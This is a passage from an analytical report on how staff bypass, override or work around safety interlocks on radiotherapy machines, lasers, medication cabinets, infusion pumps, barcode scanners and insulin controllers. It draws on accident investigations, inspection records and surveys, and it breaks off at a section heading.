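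The agency adds that the unnoticed diode failure made the double fault more likely. Suppose an interlock breaks on average once every ten years. If staff test it once a year and repair it immediately, it will be out of action for about half a year per failure, or 5% of the time. Testing it every morning cuts that to about half a day per failure, or roughly 0.014% of the time. The chance that it is broken when some other part fails drops in the same proportion. A newer international standard calls for tests of protection against excessive dose rates between or before irradiations, but the Białystok machine's design predates that standard.

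### Interlocks that staff learned to bypass

In a different set of documented cases, staff at laboratories and industrial sites bypassed an interlock because it, or the equipment around it, was unreliable. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2005) describes one at a plant that sterilised medical supplies with cobalt-60, an intensely radioactive metal. To irradiate the supplies, the plant raised racks of cobalt from a pool of water. In April 2004, the switch that indicated when the racks were up was not working properly. When an operator tried to repair it, faults caused the interlocks to block access to the room.

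The site's alternate radiation safety officer authorised the operator to go in through the exit for finished products and open the locked personnel door from inside. Staff had been getting around the interlocks for years. After six hours of work, the operator tested the repair by raising and lowering the racks. He had left a ladder over the pool, and it jammed one rack in the raised position. The control panel correctly showed that the rack was still exposed. Both men assumed this was another false signal, and the officer authorised a second entry.

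The operator entered with a colleague, saw an unexpectedly high reading on his radiation meter and told the other man to leave. Within seconds, the two men had received doses of 44 and 28 millisieverts. US rules limit radiation workers to 50 millisieverts a year.

The Department of Energy calls this a defeat, but in this report's terms it was closer to a workaround, because the men reached the room by another route. Staff also dismissed a true warning because earlier ones had been false. The officer's approval added no protection, because he shared the operator's mistaken belief and had no separate evidence about the rack.

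The summary also reports two cases in which people defeated interlocks without harming anyone. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, a microswitch prevented a powerful X-ray machine from running unless a roll-up door was fully closed. The door had loosened with age and no longer pressed the switch reliably, so staff wedged a screwdriver into the gap. Managers discovered the screwdriver in May 2004. At the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility in Virginia, a physicist fixed metal plates to interlock switches on two test vessels because the switches sometimes failed to register a closed lid. A worker noticed one of the plates in the same month, about six months after the physicist had fitted them.

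In both places, the interlock had been stopping safe work, and the workaround also disabled it when the door or lid really was open. Such cases support ISO's advice to remove people's motive for defeating interlocks. The Virginia site replaced the switches and reconfigured them to be more reliable.

### Lasers that workers believed were safe

On 14 July 2004, an undergraduate at Los Alamos lost the central vision in her left eye while looking into a chamber of suspended soil particles. Her supervisor was using a laser as a lamp. Flash lamps inside this type of laser supply energy to a crystal, and a fast shutter called a Q-switch can release that energy as an intense pulse. The supervisor believed he had disconnected the Q-switch trigger, so that only the lamps would operate. He removed the metal beam stop behind the chamber, looked in, and invited the student to look too, though neither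 wore protective goggles.

*LANL Investigation of a Laser Eye Injury* (2004), by the laboratory's investigators Tarantino, Derkacs and colleagues, found that the laser could not have fired with the settings the supervisor described, but that three other combinations of cables and switches would have made it fire. At the student's likely position, the lamps alone produced about 4% of the maximum safe exposure for the eye, while the two pulsed modes the team measured produced 840 and 1,040 times the maximum. The supervisor had relied on several signs that the laser was off, including a card that glows in infrared light. But burns covered most of the card's active area, and a small beam could have landed on a spot that no longer glowed.

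The laboratory had a door interlock that could shut off the laser when someone entered, and a bypass box for overriding it. The supervisor often worked without the interlock active. This was dangerous for visitors but did not cause the injury, because the student was already in the room. The relevant barrier was the beam stop. It had no interlock, although the laboratory's own guidance recommended one for critical beam stops, and the laser was wrongly believed to be off.

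That belief also misled other people. Odom recounts in *Los Alamos Laser Eye Injury Investigation* that the supervisor insisted to the clinic that the laser had been off, and the physician's assistant diagnosed a detached retina unrelated to work. The room's warning lights could not have shown whether the laser was on, because staff set them by hand, independently of the laser's actual state.

A technician at Idaho National Laboratory made a similar mistake in August 2011 while servicing an industrial laser. *Lessons Learned from a Laser Injury Event* (Staley and Butler, 2013) reports that he and two colleagues believed the machine was in "simmer" mode, in which the power is too low to produce a beam outside the laser's optical cavity. The console was displaying "beam on" and a power of 2,500 watts. He reached in to place a target and suffered second-degree burns on two fingers.

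Two companies had made the laser's main parts and trained the technicians separately. On one company's service screen, the laser fired briefly and returned to simmer. The technicians were using the other company's alignment screen, which kept the beam running up to a closed shutter. They were relying on a safe mode that the laser was not in. The shutter protected anyone working beyond it, but the technicians were working on the laser's side of it. Staley and Butler do not report that anyone defeated an interlock.

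A strict safety policy may have contributed to the accident. The laser manufacturer's procedure required technicians to switch off the high voltage before reaching into the beam path. The site preferred a full lockout, in which workers isolate the equipment and lock it off, but alignment requires power to keep the optics at a stable temperature. Because the procedure did not meet the lockout policy, planners left it out of the work order, and the technicians worked from memory and did not switch off the high voltage.

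The Department of Energy states in its summary that bypassing an interlock is never acceptable. But after the Idaho accident, the site wrote rules for working with interlocks bypassed, including a check with heat-sensitive paper that no beam is present. The Idaho approach is more realistic for maintenance that requires a live machine, because if a site forbids such work, people will still have to do it, but without instructions.

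### What an investigation can and cannot establish

An investigation explains an accident most convincingly when someone can reproduce the fault. Hager could trigger Malfunction 54 on demand, and AECL then produced a similar fault on its own machine. Borger's finding allows a comparison between two machines, because the same software error killed patients on the one that relied on software for protection but only blew fuses on the one with independent hardware protection.

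The other reconstructions are weaker. The IAEA's team reached Białystok in December 2001, more than nine months after the accident. Engineers had repaired the machine, left it dismantled for months, then reassembled it the day before the team arrived. The IAEA says its reconstruction does not fully explain the patients' doses. At Los Alamos, the supervisor and the student began rearranging the equipment immediately after the injury, and nobody secured the room for five days. The accounts of the settings also conflicted, so the investigators could not determine which of the three combinations had been in use.

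Leveson and Turner say they had no direct access to information about AECL's software development or quality control and inferred most of it from letters and other documents. They also warn that it is hard to describe an accident without unintentionally filtering the facts.

Investigations cannot show how often overrides cause harm, because that would require the total number of overrides, including the great majority after which nothing happened. Suppose operators press P after 99 of every 100 pauses, whether or not the pause is dangerous. Investigators would then find that the operator pressed P in about 99% of accidents involving a pause, whether one pause in a hundred was dangerous or one in a million.

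The number of accidents is uncertain too. Leveson and Turner cite a study by US government auditors that found the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. At the time of the Therac-25 accidents, American law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such events. The first known victim, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said this was impossible. As far as Leveson and Turner could determine, nobody reported her case to the FDA until after the Tyler accidents.

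Investigators also know the outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Staley and Butler write that the signs on the Idaho console would have alerted the technician in charge if he had not overlooked them. Before the burn, the technicians took "beam on" to mean the same as simmer, and nearly identical work on a similar laser had gone smoothly two weeks earlier. "Beam on" seems an obvious warning now that the outcome is known. It would be fairer to judge an override by what the same signal had meant on days when nothing went wrong, but few accident reports record those days.

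Most of these cases came to light because someone was hurt, so they over-represent overrides that ended badly. The screwdriver and the metal plates are partial exceptions, since staff found them before anyone was injured. Almost none of the cases involve someone who helped a patient by overriding a faulty interlock. The Department of Energy reports that a study of laser safety at its sites found bypassing interlocks to be "a fairly common practice", but does not say how many devices the study examined or how many had a bypassed interlock.

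## Investigations of medication cabinets opened without approval

Government inspectors used override logs from dispensing cabinets to reconstruct a patient's death in Nashville, Tennessee, in December 2017, and a series of very large opioid doses at a hospital in Columbus, Ohio, between 2015 and 2018. Both hospitals' cabinets ran on conventional software and normally required a pharmacist's approval before releasing a drug.

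### The search for Versed

Charlene Murphey, aged 75, entered Vanderbilt University Medical Center on 24 December with bleeding in her brain. Two days later, she was alert, stable and waiting for a bed on an ordinary ward when staff took her for a PET scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her, so her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam.

*Another NMBA Accident* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2018) and *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* (Institute for Safe Medication Practices) both describe what happened next, based on the federal inspection report.

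1. At 2:47 p.m. the order appeared in the hospital's system, and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later.
2. A nurse went to the cabinet in neurological intensive care to fetch the drug. She was training a new colleague and had been on her way to another task in the emergency department.
3. She opened Murphey's list of drugs and typed "VE". The cabinet searched generic names unless the user changed a setting, so it did not find Versed.
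4. She switched to override, typed "VE" again while talking to her trainee, and chose the first drug on the screen, which was vecuronium.
5. At 2:59 the cabinet released a vial. She took it to radiology, dissolved the powder, injected some of it and left.
6. A member of the transport staff later found Murphey unresponsive, and at 3:29 the hospital called a resuscitation team.

Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious. Staff restarted Murphey's heart, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. She died early the next morning after doctors withdrew life support.

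The pharmacist had approved the Versed ten minutes before the nurse overrode the cabinet, so the interlock's condition was already met. She could have taken the drug without an override by searching for its generic name, midazolam. But the screen showed the same result for a search under the wrong name as for a missing approval.

### What the override caused and what later checks could have caught

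Murphey's list contained no vecuronium, because no doctor had ordered it. The nurse could reach it only by leaving that list, so the override was necessary for the accident but far from enough to cause it. If she had typed "MI" in override mode and picked midazolam, she would have had the right drug with a valid order, and the override would have been harmless, like others in the log.

She went past several warnings. A red box on the cabinet's screen stated that overrides were for urgent orders. This message apparently appeared with every override, so it could not help her tell vecuronium from midazolam (Versed). Patient Safety Solutions calls it much too vague and suspects that the nurse thought her task was urgent. A hospital safety manager also described an alert that the drug was not in the patient's profile. This alert was more specific, but a nurse who had just failed to find Versed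 in the profile would have expected it.

The vial itself gave much better evidence that the drug was not Versed. The front label carried the drug's name, the cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT", and the contents were a powder, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. The nurse told inspectors that she had read the mixing instructions on the back but had not rechecked the name. That check would have taken a second or two, so skipping it was the clearest mistake in the sequence.

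A second person at the cabinet might have noticed the name. Hospital policy listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug, but the Institute for Safe Medication Practices found that the hospital required no specific precaution before staff removed it by override. Patient Safety Solutions cites a Canadian calculation in which two independent checks, each with a 5% error rate, would both fail only 1 time in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). It also reports that double checks reduce medication errors by only about 30% in published research, which would lower a 5% error rate to 3.5%, or about 1 in 29. A trainee listening to her instructor at the time could hardly have checked the drug independently.

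Bedside barcode scanning would have shown that the vial did not match the order, but the hospital had not yet installed it in radiology.

Monitoring was the last safeguard. The radiology nurses had declined to give the sedative because Murphey would need monitoring afterwards. When a technician asked Murphey's own nurse whether she needed monitoring, the nurse said no and sent a colleague to give the injection. It is unclear whether anyone mentioned monitoring to that colleague. Technicians could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was too coarse to show whether she was breathing. They assumed she had closed her eyes to rest or because of the lights. She lay there for 25 to 30 minutes. Patient Safety Solutions argues that heart and oxygen monitoring would probably have revealed the problem while there was still a chance of preventing brain damage.

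The failure to monitor Murphey was unrelated to the override. Midazolam can also suppress breathing, so she would have been at some risk even if she had received the right drug.

### The hospital's account

The hospital fired the nurse, RaDonda Vaught, on 3 January 2018. According to a timeline from UTCLE, the University of Texas law school's continuing-education programme, it did so because she had not followed the "five rights" of giving medicine: right patient, drug, dose, route and time. A hospital officer later told inspectors that she had gone past numerous safety points.

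The hospital also took vecuronium off its override list. It kept rocuronium, a similar drug that works faster, on the list because a delay in an emergency could harm a patient who needed a breathing tube. In November 2018, a hospital pharmacist typed "RO" and selected rocuronium while inspectors watched, and the drawer opened. The bin inside had an orange sticker warning that the drug stops breathing.

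The Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that emergency intubation may require one such drug, which is a good argument for keeping it available. The hospital's pharmacy manager added that rocuronium is a generic name and so would appear when a nurse searched for it. But Vaught had not been searching for a paralysing drug, and a nurse who typed "RO" for Rocephin, the brand name of a common antibiotic, could be offered rocuronium in the same way.

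Outside agencies learned of the error slowly. Vaught told the doctors as soon as a colleague noticed the vial, and she filed an internal report that afternoon, but the hospital did not report the death to the state. A doctor told the medical examiner's office about a possible medication error but did not name a drug. According to an official at the office, the doctor described the error as hearsay. The office accepted the brain bleed as the cause of death and declined the case. Murphey's chart had no entry for the injection. Vaught said this was because a manager had told her the new record system would capture it.

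The cabinet's log became the best surviving record, but it did not show the dose, which remains unknown. Staff kept two syringes, one with 8 millilitres left and one with 1.5, both labelled as salt water. If Vaught dissolved the drug in 10 millilitres, as the label directed, she gave Murphey about 2 milligrams or about 8.5, depending on which syringe she used. Vaught believed she had given 1 milligram. One hospital official argued that such a small dose could not be said to have contributed to the death, but the doctor who treated Murphey after her cardiac arrest regarded the error as the leading explanation.

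A complaint eventually led to an inspection of the hospital from 31 October to 8 November 2018. The *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, reported an immediate threat to patients' safety. The inspectors faulted the hospital for not adding safeguards on overrides for paralysing and other high-alert drugs. In its reply, the hospital said its plan of correction was not an admission, and set new rules for monitoring patients during transport and after medication.

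### The criminal case against the nurse

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and she lost her nursing licence. At her trial in March 2022, a lead investigator testified that the state had found that the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility". KFF Health News reported in *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* that the authorities still pursued penalties and charges only against her.

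The jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. In May the judge sentenced her to three years' probation under judicial diversion, which lets first-time offenders who complete it have their records expunged. Prosecutors had opposed diversion but not probation, according to Court TV's *Ex-nurse sentenced to probation in patient medication death*.

### Large opioid doses in Columbus

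In January 2019, the Ohio Department of Health inspected a Columbus hospital for CMS. The inspection record gives the hospital's address as 6001 East Broad Street. *Mount Carmel Placed In 'Immediate Jeopardy' By Centers For Medicare And Medicaid* (2019), from the local broadcaster WOSU, identified Mount Carmel West as the hospital at risk of losing federal funding. The hospital had dismissed an intensive care doctor, William Husel, over what it called excessive doses of the opioid fentanyl. Prosecutors later charged him with murder, and in April 2022 a jury acquitted him on all 14 counts that went to trial.

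The inspectors examined the hospital's controls, which are a separate matter from the doctor's guilt. They reviewed the records of 27 patients who had received large doses of opioids or sedatives. Most were critically ill, and many families had agreed to withdraw life support. For 24 of the 27, staff had taken drugs from the cabinet by override. A doctor told the inspectors that nothing prevented staff from using overrides repeatedly, and the chief pharmacy officer could not explain how staff had been able to keep doing so for so long.

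A hospital document put the usual adult dose of fentanyl at 25 to 100 micrograms, while the doses in these records ranged from 400 to 2,000. The comparison needs care because the document was last updated after all 27 patients had died, and patients who have been on opioid infusions can need more than the usual amount. The hospital's guidance on easing a patient's removal from a ventilator did not mention fentanyl, so it gave pharmacists no limit to apply.

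The pharmacist's approval failed in several different ways, as four of the records show:

| Inspectors' patient number | Fentanyl (micrograms) | Order entered | Pharmacist's approval | Taken from cabinet | Given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 500 | 8:13 p.m. | 8:22 p.m. | 8:23 p.m., no override recorded | 8:28 p.m. |
| 6 | 1,000 | 11:23 p.m. | 11:24 p.m. | 11:24 p.m., by override | 11:32 p.m. |
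| 8 | 800 | 12:11 a.m. | 1:19 a.m. | By override, time not recorded | 12:11 a.m. |
| 18 | 1,000 | 11:20 p.m. | None mentioned | 10:59 p.m., by override | 11:20 p.m. |

Patient 8 had been dead for 37 minutes when the pharmacist approved the dose. For Patient 18, staff took out the drug 21 minutes before anyone entered the order. In 11 of the 27 records, staff took out at least one drug before its order was entered. A doctor may have given a spoken instruction first, but a pharmacist cannot review an order that is not yet in the system.

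More overrides do not explain the other two rows. Patient 12's dose was five times the top of the usual range but passed through the gate as designed. For Patient 6, a pharmacist approved ten times the top of the range within about a minute and noted that it complied with standard treatment. Another patient also received 1,000 micrograms, which a pharmacist had approved half an hour earlier. In 7 of the 27 cases, a pharmacist had approved or suggested the dose beforehand. In one of these, the pharmacist persuaded the doctor to halve a 1,000-microgram order, but the recorded reason was a fentanyl shortage.

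Stopping every override would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Requiring authorisation protects patients only if the approver has a standard for judging the order and is willing to refuse it.

### One mistake and an unreviewed pattern

In Nashville, the nurse removed a drug that nobody had ordered, and it harmed Murphey within minutes. A review of every override the next morning would have come too late to help her.

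In Columbus, staff generally took out what the doctor ordered. The records run from February 2015 to November 2018, so a review after the first few cases could have raised questions in time for later patients. Counting overrides would probably not have been enough, because 24 cases in 45 months is about one every eight weeks, which would barely change a busy hospital's total. The amounts were far more conspicuous, with staff removing 32 vials of fentanyl for one patient in 21 minutes.

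The hospital's correction plan included daily reviews of high-risk overrides, fewer drugs on the override list and less opioid stock in the cabinets, according to WOSU's *Mount Carmel Outlines Failed Safeguards, Corrective Actions In New Plan* (2019).

Like the radiotherapy investigations, these two cannot show how often overrides go wrong. Patient Safety Solutions cites a somewhat broader source, a 2015 review of incidents reported in Pennsylvania in which staff had overridden some kind of health technology. More than three-quarters of the incidents involved dispensing cabinets. The most common problem was an unauthorised drug, often one with no order, followed by the wrong drug. Because the review also relies on incident reports, it is better evidence of the kinds of error than of their rate.

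### Individual blame and system design

Leaders at both hospitals emphasised what individuals had done. Mount Carmel's chief executive said the staff involved "ignored the safeguards we had in place". The hospital put at least 23 employees on leave. Some employees told WOSU that the hospital's policies were too unclear to justify punishing people who had followed a doctor's orders.

The case for holding individuals responsible is strongest in Nashville. Vaught could have read the label without better software, and the warning on the cap was accurate, unlike the false alarms that teach people to stop looking. *Experts Pile on the Case of Convicted Nurse*, published by ICD10monitor, rejected the argument that she should have been protected by "just culture", an approach in which employers treat an honest slip differently from a reckless choice. The article argued that a nurse must meet a minimum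 of responsibility to benefit from this approach, and that Vaught had circumvented established safety mechanisms. It also rejected the concern that her prosecution would discourage others from reporting errors, arguing that people can learn from an event even if the person responsible suffers serious consequences.

Her defence said that overriding had become routine at the hospital. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*, reported her statement that Murphey's care had required at least 20 cabinet overrides in three days. Her lawyer said that faulty links between the hospital's new record system, its cabinets and its pharmacy were delaying drugs, and that the hospital had staff override the cabinets as a temporary solution. The Versed order was not delayed, as the pharmacist approved it in two minutes. But a nurse used to delays would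 naturally assume that a drug missing from the list was late, and would override without trying another name.

The drug's history also supports the case against the system. Patient Safety Solutions cites 154 reports of errors involving paralysing agents in Pennsylvania over five years, and 47% of the drugs staff had meant to give were not paralysing agents. So many similar mistakes are hard to blame on one careless nurse. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices had seen many of the same weaknesses in other hospitals, including cabinets that offer a list of drugs after staff type one or two letters.

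Hundreds of health workers rallied outside the court on the day of Vaught's sentencing, warning that treating such mistakes as crimes would lead to more deaths (Associated Press, 2022). Two cases cannot settle whether prosecution suppresses reporting. But in the Nashville investigation, inspectors learned much of what they knew about the search, the conversation with the trainee and the unread label from a telephone interview with Vaught. A nurse who expected to be prosecuted might well have refused to answer.

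The cabinet's design explains more about why overrides go wrong than the nurse's negligence does, although a court can reasonably find her negligent for not reading a label. Ten months after the hospital dismissed her, staff could still open a drawer containing a paralysing drug by typing two letters. In Columbus, the overrides continued for almost four years and involved many nurses and pharmacists, so replacing any one of them would probably have changed little.

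## Records and surveys of overrides on pumps, treatment couches and insulin systems

Accident investigators start from an injury, so they seldom learn how often people override the same equipment without harm. Equipment logs and staff surveys can also capture these harmless overrides. The logs and surveys in this section cover infusion pumps, treatment couches and barcode scanners that follow fixed rules, and insulin controllers that mostly use conventional control equations rather than machine learning.

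### Pump records from 90 institutions

The largest of these studies, which Souza and colleagues published in September 2026, covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. The pumps gave about 3.8 million alerts that staff could override, and staff overrode 96.4% of them, including 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of rate-change warnings. The records run from January 2014 to September 2020 and come from a single type of pump. Souza and colleagues work for the pump maker Baxter, which has a commercial interest in showing that alert software catches errors.

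Staff reprogrammed the pump after about 136,000 of the alerts they could have overridden, and these make up only 32% of the study's "good catches". The other 68% are hard-limit alerts, which the study counts as catches whatever the nurse did next. Excluding hard-limit alerts, there was about one catch for every 97 infusions run from the drug library. Even that rate may overstate the benefit because, as Souza and colleagues acknowledge, the pooled data cannot show whether the original entry would have hurt anyone.

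The data also cannot show whether an override was right, because they contain no drug names, reasons or outcomes. They are equally consistent with 1% of the overridden alerts being for real errors and with only one in 10,000. At 1%, about 37,000 errors went ahead despite a warning, compared with at most 136,000 that staff corrected after an alert they could have overridden. At one in 10,000, the number falls to about 370.

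Hospitals' pumps gave an average of 33 alerts per 100 infusions run from the drug library, but the rate varied widely between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 12. At a typical hospital, staff acted on between 2% and 5% of the alerts they could override. Hospitals that met the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' target of running at least 95% of infusions from the library did not have a significantly lower override rate than the others. Using the library more often does not seem to make staff more likely to act on alerts.

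### Alerts in a neonatal unit

Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, examined about 370,000 starts of continuous drug infusions in one American neonatal intensive care unit from 2014 to 2016. There were about 4 alerts per 100 starts, and nurses overrode 73.6% of them. Excluding hard-limit alerts, which nobody could override, nurses overrode about 75%, well below the 92.9% for soft limits in the larger study.

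The neonatal nurses may have had better alerts, or they may have been more cautious with very sick infants. But when they did not override an alert, they usually cancelled the infusion and restarted it, which a nurse can do in basic mode. About 13% of infusion starts in the unit used basic mode. Some nurses may therefore have given the same dose after cancelling.

The pumps also stopped 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some for doses many times the limit, including one at 29 times. Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of these stops by hand. They judged 15 to be real discrepancies, while the other 5 may have come from nurses trying to fill the tubing quickly before an infusion. Nurses explained that they entered two to four times the dose so that filling took 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour. With only 20 cases, the true share of real discrepancies could be anywhere from about half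 to nine-tenths. The review is still better evidence than a count of stops, because it shows that hard limits caught dangerous entries, including misplaced decimal points and confusion between two drugs, and that some stops did not catch an error.

A few patients accounted for a large share of the alerts. In one month, a single patient had 827 alerts on two drugs, the sedative midazolam and the opioid hydromorphone. If nurses overrode all of them, that patient accounted for about 7% of the unit's overrides in three years. Repeated alerts mostly involved patients who needed unusually high doses, commonly at the end of life, when doctors had greatly increased their sedatives and painkillers. Nurses were probably right to override most of these alerts, but a nurse who has dismissed the same alert dozens of times may also dismiss one caused by a typing error.

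The override rate rose from 71% in 2014 to 76% in 2016. Melton and colleagues suggest that nurses may have become desensitised, since the unit made no significant changes to its limits or policy. But their statistical test treats every alert as a separate event. One patient can produce hundreds of alerts, so a few more such patients in 2016 could have raised the rate even if nurses responded as before.

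### Missed mistakes and needless stops on treatment couches

The unit in that study could only guess how many real errors its limits missed. Hadley and colleagues tried to estimate this for radiotherapy couches. They set the tolerance so that about 5% of treatment sessions would trigger a warning on any one axis, because they feared that more would burden the clinic and lead therapists to mistrust the warnings.

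The tolerances were tested on records from 321 patients. When the software compared each day's couch position with the first day's, it detected only 29% to 60% of unusual positions, depending on the axis and the part of the body. Comparing with a running average instead raised the detection rate to between 47% and 73% for every group except patients having whole-brain treatment. It also reduced needless stops. Among breast patients, for example, the share of sessions with a warning on at least one axis fell from 19% to 9%. By contrast, a clinic that only tightens the tolerance will detect more mistakes but also stop more correct treatments.

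For whole-brain patients, detection of unusual heights fell from 60% to 20%. Their position on the first day was a better guide than the average for about the first six sessions, possibly because staff took set-up images on the first day and then only on every fifth day. Neither method can detect a mistake on the first day, because there is nothing to compare the position with.

Hadley and colleagues had no list of confirmed mistakes, so they could test only how well warnings detected statistically unusual positions. In their simulation, warnings were about as common as unusual positions, so the share of warnings that were correct roughly equalled the share of unusual positions detected. Both were about a third with the first-day method and nearly three-quarters with averaging. Real set-up mistakes are presumably much rarer than unusual positions. If one session in 1,000 involved a mistake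 and one in ten triggered a warning, at most 1% of warnings could indicate a mistake. Therapists would then be right to continue after nearly every warning, provided they had rechecked the patient.

### Who may override a couch tolerance

At Michigan's first-day warning rate of 12% to 20%, a machine treating 30 patients a day would produce about four to six warnings daily, so frequent overrides don't necessarily mean that therapists are careless.

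Chinsky, Patel and colleagues surveyed North American clinics about couch overrides after overrides had become a daily event in their own (*A survey on table tolerances and couch overrides in radiotherapy*, 2016). In December 2014 they emailed 3,153 members of a professional association of medical physicists, and 361 (11%) replied. Of these, 86% said their institution allowed couch overrides. Where they were allowed, 34% of respondents reported them daily and 28% weekly. Respondents answered for their whole institution, so a daily override could mean one patient in ten or one in a hundred.

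About 90% of respondents who answered the question said that therapists, who position the patient and run the machine, could override the tolerance. At 24% of institutions, only therapists could. Other institutions reserved the decision for physicists, doctors or dosimetrists (who plan the dose). Some respondents added that only senior therapists could do so, or that two people had to agree.

The most common response to an override was to document the reason, reported by 57% of respondents. Just over half said that staff took an image of the patient, about a third that they notified a physicist, and about 12% that they simply continued the treatment. An image gives the strongest protection of these steps because it provides independent evidence of the patient's position before the beam comes on. Only 43% of institutions always required one, and another 17% did in some circumstances, such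 as when the couch was more than a centimetre beyond its tolerance.

Roughly half the respondents also reported their tolerances. The most common value for treatments of the brain, head and neck was 1 centimetre. For the other main sites, about a quarter reported tolerances of at least 5 centimetres along the length of the couch and from side to side. With limits that loose, a serious mistake can go undetected when a patient has two treatment sites. If therapists do not move the couch after treating the first site, beams meant for the second may strike the first.

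Several respondents justified large tolerances by saying they relied on images, and a couple had stopped using tolerances because they imaged every patient. Relying on images is reasonable if staff read them correctly, but Chinsky and colleagues reply that staff can misread an image and that many clinics take images only every other day or once a week.

The survey found no significant relationship between how tight a clinic's tolerances were and how often it used overrides, though one might expect tighter tolerances to lead to more of them. It did not cover how firmly clinics held patients in place or how many they treated, and either could hide the effect. Almost all the respondents were physicists, so most were estimating how often other people pressed the override key.

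### Barcode scanners and copied wristbands

In a bedside barcode system, the nurse scans the drug's package and the patient's wristband, and the software compares both with the order. If they do not match, or a code will not scan, the nurse can override the check and record a reason.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. In one month's records from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the check on the drug for 10.3% of the medications they gave and the check on the patient 4.2% of the time. The 96.4% for pumps is not directly comparable with these rates because it is a share of alerts, not of treatments. Souza and colleagues' data work out at about 28 overrides per hundred infusions run from the library.

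Most of the barcode overrides involved codes that the system could not read. In 24,620 of the 31,772 drug overrides, nurses reported only that the code would not scan, and another 5,062 entries described a damaged or missing code on the drug. The most common reason for overriding the patient check was a missing or unreadable wristband, with 3,631 entries. In these cases, the system had failed to make the comparison, so the patient lost the protection of the check even though the nurse had not rejected a warning.

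The researchers also watched nurses at work and interviewed staff, and found practices that the override log could not show. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. Some nurses attached extra copies of patients' wristband codes to carts, scanners and door frames, or wore them on their belts and sleeves, to scan a code without reaching the patient's wrist. The software then registers a match even if a different patient is in the bed. Other nurses scanned one package several times instead of each package in a dose, which could hide a tablet of the wrong strength.

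The equipment caused some workarounds. When a computer cart was too big for the patient's room, the nurse left it in the corridor and took only the scanner inside. If the wristband did not match, the warning appeared on a screen the nurse could not see. Koppel and colleagues listed the types of workaround but did not measure how often each occurred, so it is unclear from their study whether copied wristbands were more common than overrides.

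### Carbohydrates that nobody ate

Insulin users can get a larger dose from a controller by entering carbohydrates they do not eat. In a review, *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, Nefs (2022) describes these "phantom boluses" as one way people try to keep control of a system they distrust. Nefs suggests that such tricks may be more common than clinicians realise, because many users hesitate to mention them, but gives no figure.

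One user in *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, an interview study of women with open-source insulin systems, added "a few more fake carbs" after changes to her settings had not worked. The controller then responded more aggressively because it calculated that she still had food to digest.

Some clinicians also recommend entering false carbohydrates. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a 2025 statement by Italian experts, discusses a controller that reduces the meal dose if it predicts low blood sugar, a feature the user cannot turn off. The statement suggests entering 10% to 70% more carbohydrate than the woman plans to eat. It advises users of another system, Control-IQ, not to rely on false entries. Yet *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* reports that two pregnant patients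 on Control-IQ needed override doses or false entries to bring down high blood sugar, partly because the system's target was not low enough. In *Education Practices of Dietitians Across Australia and New Zealand*, a survey with only 20 respondents, two recommended entering false carbohydrates after a meal.

These recommendations suggest that the interlock is sometimes wrong for the patient. But false entries also carry a risk. Suppose a person needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers blood sugar by 2 millimoles per litre. A 50-gram meal calls for 5 units. If the person enters 65 grams, the controller gives 6.5 units, and the extra 1.5 units lower blood sugar by another 3 millimoles per litre. That is an improvement if the person's blood sugar would otherwise have settled at 11, since it ends up at 8, but if it would have settled at 6, it falls to 3,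 which is dangerously low. The controller can reduce later insulin but cannot remove insulin already delivered. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that these systems cannot offset an excessive dose for overestimated carbohydrates.

### Why false input leaves no override record

A person who overrides an interlock gives the machine correct information and rejects its decision. With false input, the person accepts the machine's rules but changes the information they act on. The interlock does not act because its condition appears to be met, so a false entry is a workaround. The records look different as a result:

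| Action | What the software receives | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse confirms a dose past a soft limit | The dose the nurse intends to give | An alert and an override |
| A nurse scans a copied wristband code | A valid code, whoever is in the bed | A successful check |
| An insulin user gives an extra dose by hand | The true extra dose | An extra dose |
| An insulin user enters 15 grams that nobody ate | A larger meal than the real one | A meal and its usual dose |

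A false entry can also distort the controller's later dosing. If the user in the invented case gives the extra 1.5 units by hand, the controller counts them and can hold back insulin afterwards. If the user instead enters 15 grams of imaginary food, the controller still counts the insulin, but it may also give more to cover a rise in blood sugar that the food will not cause.

Clinicians who review the data later face the same problem, and may conclude that the patient eats large meals or that the controller's ordinary meal doses are working well. Participants in a trial in children and adolescents are asked to record the time, amount and context of each false entry in a separate logbook, according to its registration, Veeva's *fake carbs practice with aid system minimed 780g in children and adolescents*. This would hardly be necessary if the pump's own data distinguished false entries from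 real meals.

Designers can instead let users request more insulin without reporting food they haven't eaten. *Impact of Ultra-Rapid Insulin on Boost and Ease-Off* describes a controller, developed in Cambridge, with a "Boost" function for times such as illness. While Boost is on, the controller calculates doses as if the user needed about 35% more insulin, but still adjusts them to the glucose reading. This gives a user whose blood sugar is already falling some protection that a fixed dose for uneaten food does not provide.

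### The reasons people give

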